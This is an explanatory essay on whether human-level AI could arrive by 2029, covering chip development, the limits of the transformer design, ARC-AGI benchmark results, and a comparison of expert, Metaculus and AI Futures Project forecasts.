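Cerebras spent $8 million a month for three years before its chip worked, according to 虎嗅网. It had to develop its own cooling, power supply and assembly tools, and a way to route around the faults that every wafer contains. Good hardware can also fail for a long time because customers don't yet need it. Cerebras waited years for demand because the industry was mainly buying chips for training, and its chips were best at inference.

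To finish by the end of 2029, a four-month training run has to start by the end of August. If filling the data centres takes two years, as it did with Blackwell, the first racks must ship by about August 2027. If designing the chip takes three years, work on it had to begin in 2024. AI may speed up the design, since agents already help to design software for chips, but it cannot remove the time that factories and physical tests take. Even if AI halved the design time of a project started now, the first chips would come out in mid-2028 and would not fill data centres until mid-2030.

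Running a finished model is easier than training one, because one system might be enough for a demonstration. A chip released in early 2029 could still run a human-level AI that a company had trained on GPUs, though the chip could not have been necessary for the training.

Some companies' own dates are later than Kurzweil's. Tan's timeline of 10 to 15 years ends between 2036 and 2041. *Huawei's 'chip queen' unveils Tau Scaling Law* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei hopes by 2031 to match the density of the most advanced planned chips, using a new design that doesn't need the ASML machines it cannot buy. Both projects could matter greatly in the 2030s.

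Software adds further delay, because programmers have spent many years adapting AI programs to GPUs and a new processor needs its own compiler, libraries and debugging tools. Cerebras offers partners ready-made software that routes requests and moves data between its wafers and GPUs, so they don't have to write everything themselves. AI agents that can write GPU programs should make this work much cheaper, but they cannot remove a basic mismatch between a model and a processor, such as when the model constantly needs data from thousands of separate memory sections.

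The last obstacle is the quantity of new hardware. Cerebras plans 700 megawatts of data centre capacity, which is 1% or less of the roughly 70 to 100 gigawatts the world will add by the end of 2029 if spending on AI hardware stays flat. Nvidia's Groq chips may spread faster because Nvidia can sell them with its own racks. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that the chips had reached full production in August 2026.

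### Required, or useful for cost and energy

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest test of whether brain-like placement of memory gives an AI new abilities. It runs both on standard hardware and on Cerebras wafers, which keep the model's parameters beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. The wafers make it several times as fast, which is useful, particularly for long reasoning, but Cerebras itself reports that the quality of the work is the same.

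Even an AI that copied the brain's signals one by one might not require new hardware. Suppose it had to fetch a separate number from ordinary memory 10¹⁵ times a second, at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules each:

10¹⁵ × 1.3×10⁻⁹ joules = 1.3 megawatts

10¹⁵ × 2.6×10⁻⁹ joules = 2.6 megawatts

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $100 to $200 an hour. The same work on 20 watts would cost less than a fifth of a cent an hour. Hardware that could make so many fetches at once would add a great deal to the $100 to $200. Such an AI would therefore need a brain-like chip before millions of people could use it, but a large company could probably afford to run one without such a chip.

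The case that human-level AI requires new processors and systems would be much stronger if the brain's work took 10²¹ operations a second or more and no simpler program could replace it, or if human-level AI depended on a kind of learning that GPUs ran thousands of times too slowly. Either is possible, but either would make the 2029 date less likely, because the necessary hardware could not be ready in sufficient quantity by then.

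| Family | Gain shown | Largest system built | Likely state in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI chips | Large-scale supply outside Nvidia, for the same models | New Carlisle, about 1,037 megawatts | In mass use for training and inference |
| Chips with parameters in SRAM | 5.6 times as fast on office tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol (Cerebras's test) | Commercial services for leading models | Common where speed matters, but a small share of all computing |
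| Memory and logic in one stack, and high-bandwidth flash | Estimates only: a half to a third of the power for moving data, or ten times the capacity | Ordinary high-bandwidth memory is in wide use, but the newer designs are not | First products possible, with limited effect on training |
| Analogue computing in memory | Up to 478 times as fast as an A100 at modelling brain structures | Research chips | Medical and other special uses |
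| Neuromorphic systems | 10,000 times fewer calculations in motor control | Research machines with many chips, such as Hala Point | Sensors and robots, not leading language models |
| Optical computing | None with a leading model | Prototypes | Light in wide use for links, rarely for arithmetic |
| Computing with noise | None with a leading model | Prototypes | Research and specialised sampling |
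| Goertzel's AGI board | No published result with a leading model | None known | Unlikely to affect the date |
| Mixed systems | Five times the output per megawatt of wafers alone, with GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras's commercial service | Common for running agents |

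## Judging whether AI software needs a new design

More chips allow more training, but more training helps only while a model's design can turn it into new abilities. If the transformer stops improving short of human level, no amount of 2029 hardware will be enough.

### The complexity brake

A long-standing objection to Kurzweil is that software does not improve as fast as hardware. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that nobody can write the software for human-level AI without a deep scientific understanding of how people think. They disputed Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity, so their argument applies even more strongly to 2029.

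AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks the argument into three possible routes to the software, none of which Allen and Greaves thought likely to succeed by 2045:

1. Understand the brain in detail. Progress slows because of what they called the complexity brake: the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need for the next step.
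2. Duplicate a brain from scans. This also requires knowing how the parts behave. In an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight.
3. Build something equivalent from scratch. AI research seemed far from this in 2011, and they expected the complexity brake to slow it too.

AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves had not measured the rate of progress in either field. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, no one can rule out reaching it by a given year without estimating both the speed and the distance.

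Kurzweil replied that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. He had made the same case in 2005, in a passage that *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints. He argued there that the human genome, without its redundancy, contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of design information. He also argued that the brain repeats a few basic circuits, one of them about ten billion times in the cerebellum. The biologist P. Z. Myers had already answered this in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Myers agreed about the repetition but said that every neuron is unique in important ways that the genome does not specify.

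Both have a point. If an adult brain holds about 100 terabytes, it holds at least a million times as much information as Kurzweil's figure for the genome, so most of that information must come from growth and experience. The design may be short, as Kurzweil said, but someone who knew all of it would still have to train the brain.

### What developers built instead

Kurzweil expected engineers to scan the brain, work out how each region works and re-create those principles in software. Developers instead took the third route, keeping only one loose idea from biology, the network of simple connected units. Researchers had explored this idea since before Kurzweil started out in the 1960s. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, computers were then too weak to test the idea properly.

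A modern model first learns to predict text, then learns by trial and reward. For example, it might write 64 solutions to a programming problem, and a checking program might accept five of them. Training changes the parameters to make the steps in those five more likely. Nobody has to explain to the model, or even know, what makes a good solution.

That is how developers got around the complexity brake. A programmer can write the basic design of a transformer in a few hundred lines of code, and training sets its hundreds of billions of parameters. Cannon (2011) said in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people could build such a machine without understanding it, but he expected them to use brain scans, which played almost no part.

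Allen and Greaves were right that conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive when people predict them. The transformer came out of research on machine translation, and no one could have predicted it from Kurzweil's price curve. If human-level AI needs another idea of that size, hardware trends cannot be used to predict when it will arrive.

### How a transformer works

A transformer writes one token at a time. For each new token it does the following:

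1. It turns every token so far into a list of numbers, which represents the token's meaning and position.
2. In a step called attention, it compares each token with the earlier ones and mixes in information from the most relevant.
3. It passes each token's numbers through a small neural network, which holds much of what the model knows.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 in dozens of layers, then gives a probability for every possible next token.

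Attention gives each earlier token a score for relevance and turns the scores into shares:

share of token i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

When the model processes "it" in the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big," "trophy" might score 2, "suitcase" 1 and "fit" 0. If we ignore the other words, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the numbers for "it" now contain mostly information about the trophy.

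Critics blame several limits on this design. The parameters stay fixed after training, so a model doesn't retain what it reads in one session and has to be given it again in the next. All the information about the current job has to fit in the context window, the text the model can process at once. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored an excellent 96.3% on finding particular passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, but an agent writing 42 tokens a second would fill a million-token window in less than seven hours.

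Another limit is how much data models need. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years meets about 150 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair because people also learn from sight and touch, which text describes only in part. For the same reason, the last complaint is that a model trained mainly on text has a weak grasp of the physical world. Errors in visual perception caused most of the wrong answers in Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, which supports this complaint.

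### Who wants a new design

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants AI to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene and how an action would change it. His design predicts a simplified description of the scene, such as where a car will be, rather than every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. The AI would plan by trying out actions in the model before acting. In 2025 Meta trained a system of this kind on more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot video, it could control a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. This is impressive for so little robot data, but moving objects is still very far from doing a graduate's job.

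Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate what people wrote and have no goals of their own in the world. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their actions. One obstacle is that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn if training never stops. In 2024 Sutton and colleagues showed that resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevents this. They used small networks, and nobody has shown that a leading model can keep learning this way for as long as it is in use.

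François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, separates skill from intelligence. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building a road to somewhere new. His ARC-AGI tests measure intelligence in this sense, using puzzles the test-taker hasn't seen before. He proposes program search, in which an AI looks for a short program that explains a few examples, with a neural network suggesting where to look.

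Marcus has long argued for hybrids that join neural networks with symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic. The 2026 paper *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, gives his view modest support. Their purely symbolic program scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It reached 31.53% when combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition with about 24%, although entries built on language models did far better later in the year.

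### The AAAI survey

Many researchers share these doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 24 experienced researchers wrote it and surveyed 475 people. According to van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

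When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* presented this as a verdict that the industry was heading into a dead end.

The question supports a narrower conclusion. It covered all current approaches, not just language models, but asked only about scaling them up and set no deadline. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2029 from current models plus a few new methods. The respondents, mostly academics, may also have known less than company researchers about what was coming.

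The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents in the same survey said at least half of the methods in an AI with human-like reasoning would have to be symbolic. AI agents now constantly write and run programs, which are symbolic. Whether this amounts to half of the methods depends on how one counts them, but it makes the present design harder to distinguish from a hybrid.

### What additions have achieved

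The report listed long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events among the weaknesses of AI systems at the time. Developers have since reduced some of these weaknesses without replacing the transformer.

Reasoning training came first. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it must produce a token. Writing out intermediate steps removes that limit. A model with 126 layers that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning goes through 12.6 million layers in sequence. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that scores on the first ARC-AGI test had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%. OpenAI's reasoning system o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing.

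Memory also helped. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on unfamiliar puzzle games, with no change to its parameters. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available between moves, and the other condensed old text when the context filled up. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

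Agents can also write their own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra playing a maze game with moving guards. Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then others for the combat rules and the guards' patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Other systems divide the work between agents. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one in which a model passes its theory of a game to a second agent, which builds a working simulation for planning. The system solved every public demonstration game.

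These additions include much of what the critics asked for. Astra's maze programs are a world model in code, and it found them by something like program search. But the additions are part of systems built around transformers, which weakens the case for replacing the transformer itself.

Keeping notes is still a weaker way to learn than changing the parameters, because an agent can retain only what it or another program manages to record as text or data.

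### Three predictions of failure

In 2023 LeCun argued that models which write one token at a time are doomed because their errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of leading the answer irreversibly off course, then

chance that n tokens are all right = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 100,000 tokens has almost no chance. LeCun thought fixing this would require a major redesign. Yet the models of 2026 often do better when they write more, and they have solved famous open problems with very long chains of reasoning. The calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reward training favours attempts in which the model goes back and corrects its mistakes. LeCun's prediction failed, except in cases where a model repeats the same misreading every time it checks its work.

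In 2022 Marcus listed things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, including turning any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already in such a form. One enormous proof is not "any" proof, but this prediction now looks very likely to fail three years early. Marcus can fairly answer that a language model working with a proof checker is a hybrid of the kind he recommends. Another item on his list, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, is still beyond any robot.

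The clearest reversal came on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out a game's rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. That spring the models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives their scores as 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the failures as systematic.

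Within months, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The table includes the results ARC Prize released on December 4, as listed in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles, best competition entry | 24.03% (2025) | 91.25% (2026) |
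| ARC-AGI-3, games, standard setup | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, games, with the company's own memory features | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 70.3% in the standard setup, where the model selects which notes to keep. The 30-point difference shows that memory is still a weak point. Memory mattered more than extra thinking. With the company's memory features on, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

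Some of these gains could come from practice on similar puzzles or from leaked tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the ARC-AGI-2 tasks used to test commercial models have passed through companies' systems and may have leaked. The competition entries are better evidence because they run offline on hidden puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that learned new games only through its context and its own files, with no training on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard in nine hours on a single workstation GPU.

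Chollet was partly right. He said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Models that rely on pretraining alone, without reasoning, still did poorly on the first ARC-AGI test in March 2026. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI, because the games, unlike most jobs, have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

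### What would show that a new design is needed

A low score on a new test says little by itself, as the rise from 0.43% shows. A weakness would have to persist after developers had tried more training, better memory and new tools. By 2029, any of these results would be strong evidence:

- Agents keep good notes but stop improving after a few weeks in a job, while people in the same job improve for months.
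- Models trained with ten times as much computation predict text better but fail as many real assignments as before. Repeating the Epoch AI office trial that Hong reported, with the same standard each year, would reveal this.
- A rival design matches the leading models with a hundredth of the data, or learns from video what they cannot learn at all.

Reliability deserves the closest attention. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that if language models disappointed economically, unreliability would be the most likely reason. If occasional failures become rarer with each generation, the current design will overcome them in time, but if they stay equally common across several generations, that would suggest the design is at fault.

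Such evidence might come too late for AI to reach human level by 2029. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. A new design could spread faster now, because the data centres exist and AI agents can do much of the programming. But a design that first appears in 2028 would have under two years to go from a small experiment to human level. An addition to existing models needs much less time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and within about a year every leading company had one.

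### Whether a new design would change the hardware

Most of the proposed designs would run on chips that companies are already buying. LeCun's world models are neural networks, so they use the same kind of arithmetic as transformers, but they have more video to store and read. Program search and hybrids need GPUs for the neural network and additional CPUs to run the programs it suggests.

Learning on the job would change the requirements most. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or about six if the AI also updates its parameters, so an AI that learned from everything it read would need three times the arithmetic. Memory would be a bigger problem. An H200 running a model with 100 billion parameters can serve about 200 users at once because they all share the same parameters. If each user's AI had learned different things and had its own full set of parameters, the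 chip could hold only one of them, and 200 users would need 200 chips.

A cheaper method is to keep the shared parameters and give each AI a small set of changes. If each set takes up 1 gigabyte, the chip has room for the 100-gigabyte model and the changes for about 30 AIs. For each round of tokens it has to read 130 gigabytes, so the speed is

4.8×10¹² / 1.3×10¹¹ ≈ 37 tokens per second for each AI

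That is about 1,100 tokens a second in total, compared with 9,600 when 200 users share everything. Each token would cost roughly nine times as much, which a company could afford for valuable work. Chips with more memory and bandwidth would also be most useful in this case.

Training might need less hardware than it does now. Based on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, a design that learned as efficiently as a child could in principle be trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. About 80 B200s running at a third of their rated speed could do that much computation in 100 days.

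## Comparing the forecasts for 2029

In November 2026, one group of forecasters gave AI a roughly even chance of surpassing top human experts at nearly all mental work within fourteen months. In a survey that spring, the typical expert expected AGI around 2050. Converting each forecast into the chance that a stated milestone arrives by December 31, 2029 shows how much of this gap is real disagreement.

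### Converting dates into chances

A forecast that doesn't define its milestone can't be converted for comparison with others. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich did not define AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction a year later.

A single forecast year can also mean either the most likely year or the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who gives 2027 a 30% chance, 2028 a 25% chance and later years the rest has a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2028. When the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was already 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

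Many forecasters publish only two or three points, and the chance for any date in between has to be estimated. In October 2026 users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gave the first "general AI system" a 25% chance by March 26, 2028, and a 50% chance by November 8, 2030. If the chance rises evenly between those dates,

chance by end of 2029 = 25% + 25% × (21.2 months / 31.4 months) ≈ 42%

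This is only an approximation, but an error of a few points hardly matters when forecasts differ by fifty.

### LEAP's spring 2026 survey

LEAP, the panel with the strict, price-limited definition of AGI, was surveyed between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked how likely it was that more than half the panelists would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and if they did, in what year.

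The median expert gave human-level AI an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 as the year when experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives

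by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%

by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%

by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The chance reaches 50% in about 2057. If it rises evenly from zero in May 2026 to 20% in 2039, it is about 5% at the end of 2029. The true figure is probably lower, since most forecasters would expect little of that 20% to fall in the first years.

The main weakness of the question is that it measures agreement. Experts could delay the date for years after the AI exists by arguing about whether it matches a top psychologist. The institute asks the question this way because a vote can settle it without testing every occupation.

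Critics found a more serious problem in the panel's first survey, from 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later pick each as the closest match to what happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability and later corrected. A person could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" without thinking that rapid progress had a 23% chance. Critics also objected that the survey had no option for less progress than the "slow" scenario, in which AI did about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. The AGI question avoids both problems because it asks directly for a probability and a year.

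LEAP's experts have also underestimated the pace of progress on questions that have already been settled. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, the experts' median date for an AI with an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030. Mythos Preview had a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey ended. Reaching eight hours from there takes 1.4 doublings, which would take less than ten months even at seven months per doubling.

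### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*. It forecasts a series of milestones:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): a company would rather keep the AI than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

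The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) links AI milestones through a feedback loop. AI that writes code speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The group first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulates how fast automated research leads to the later milestones.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues explained a simple version of the first step. Let u be the uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The part above 1 is the gain due to AI, and they assume it doubles at a steady pace:

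months left = doubling time × log₂((u needed − 1) / (u now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, and doubled every 3.5 months, the Automated Coder would arrive around the end of May 2027. If uplift was only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR experiment, the five-month doubling time would give May 2029.

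As well as this formula, the forecasters use METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, then adjust the results by judgement. Their August medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### Why the forecast moved in November

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

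The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. The group inferred from it a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

| How the group estimated the date of SAR | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
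| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These results agree more closely than independent evidence would, because most of them draw on data from Anthropic or on METR's report about it. The last row is also weak because it relies on the few runs that match an observation the model gave less than a 4% chance. Those runs may describe the real world, but the model or the measurement may also be wrong. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up due to AI would be only 1.24, a much weaker reason to move the forecast.

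The authors have similar doubts. They published quickly, call their search for the model's error highly preliminary, and could not settle on an explanation. They also warn that staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the cause of the speed-up. METR ruled out larger training runs as the explanation, but not more computing for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing. In one model, doubling experimental computing relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

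He also finds the staff reports implausible. Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold speed-up, but even a sevenfold one would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too large to explain that way.

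Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

### Why the two forecasts are decades apart

The definitions explain part of the gap. TED-AI only has to exist, perhaps inside one laboratory at enormous cost, while LEAP's AGI must be on sale at a limited price and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. Companies would need time to cut the cost and release the system, and experts would want to see it succeed in many workplaces before they voted. This could take several years, but it is hard to see why it would take twenty if the AI were already better than top experts at everything, including making AI cheaper.

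The two groups were far apart even when they had the same news, so the timing of LEAP's survey matters less than it seems. The survey closed six months before the November update, so its panelists had not seen METR's report or AI's mathematical results of September and October. But in April 2026, before the survey opened, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

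Most of the remaining gap comes from what forecasters expect to happen after AI automates AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, getting from SAR to TED-AI is one more research problem, and a SAR solves research problems quickly. Tadepalli notes that people who forecast later dates usually reject this reasoning. They expect progress to be slowed by the need for things outside the laboratory, such as data on how people do other jobs. A SAR could design a better training method in a day and still need months of records from a hospital or a law firm to train an AI to do the work done there. METR's report covers only AI research, so it can't settle this disagreement.

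LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would affect society at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. That is higher than the 20% implied for AGI by 2039, so at least some of them think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

### Metaculus and the survey of researchers

Metaculus has two AGI questions. The "weakly general" system has to pass a few tests of language, mathematics and game playing. The "general" system must also pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a complicated model car with a robot, so a failure in robotics could delay it until after AI can do a graduate's desk work. In October 2026, users' median forecast for the weakly general system was September 2027, and they gave a 75% chance that it would arrive by November 1, 2029.

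The median forecast for the general version was November 2030. A February copy of the question, preserved by the Longterm Wiki, shows a median of April 2033, so the forecast moved almost two and a half years earlier in about eight months.

Metaculus medians aren't always consistent with each other. Users expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, their median for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before their median for general AI. Different people answer each question, so combining the medians can give a date that none of them expects.

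In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Barnett's question about the wager between Kurzweil and Kapor collectively gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass before 2030. That looks too high. The median forecast on a related question, about a long Turing test with informed judges, was April 2029, which implies about a 54% chance by the end of that year. Kurzweil's odds are higher because he can win with one pass in several sessions, but under the ranking rule even a perfect imitator would often fail.

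The largest survey, the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, asked more than 2,700 AI researchers for their forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes its method. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves.

The combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On a separate question about when all occupations would be fully automatable, the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two answers should be close, yet the medians are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility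 that optimists are overrepresented in the sample. The 2047 median is therefore more an indication that the timing is very uncertain than evidence for that particular date.

The table puts the forecasts side by side. "About" marks estimates made by assuming an even rise between published points.

| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Method | Chance by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's Metaculus question | September 2025 | An AI wins the Kapor-Kurzweil wager | Public forecasts | 85% |
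| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Public forecasts | Just over 75% |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI, including a robot | Public forecasts | About 42% |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Model and judgement | 50% (Lifland) to almost 90% (Kokotajlo) |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI, with no deliberate slowdown | Model and judgement | More than the 35% to 65% it gives for 2027 |
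| Survey of researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Survey | About 14% |
| Survey of researchers | 2023 | All occupations are fully automatable | Survey | Under 10% |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Survey | About 5% |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | Judgement | None given; he predicts 2027 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 to 2026 | Any cognitive task an educated human can do | Price of computing | None given; he predicts 2029 |

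### Company heads and sceptics

Heads of AI companies usually give earlier dates than surveys do. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Both raise money from investors who will pay more if they believe such dates. They also see unreleased models, so their forecasts may reflect information that outsiders lack.

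Anthropic, as a company, repeated its forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but had to define its own criteria for success and judged that the forecast was unlikely to meet them.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026 and found one correct. It was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Musk's prediction, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong, and five cases are too few to estimate a success rate. It also treats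 a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does.

Sceptics have interests too, since a public critic of AI loses standing if the technology succeeds. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The next year, AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

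Named forecasters also tend to shift their dates in the same direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares people who have published at least two dated forecasts for roughly the same milestone. Several moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were reacting to the same models and often to each other, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters.

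### Kurzweil's record

Unlike them, Kurzweil has not changed his forecast, and itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he still expected human-level AI around 2029. How much weight his persistence deserves depends on how accurate his other predictions have been.

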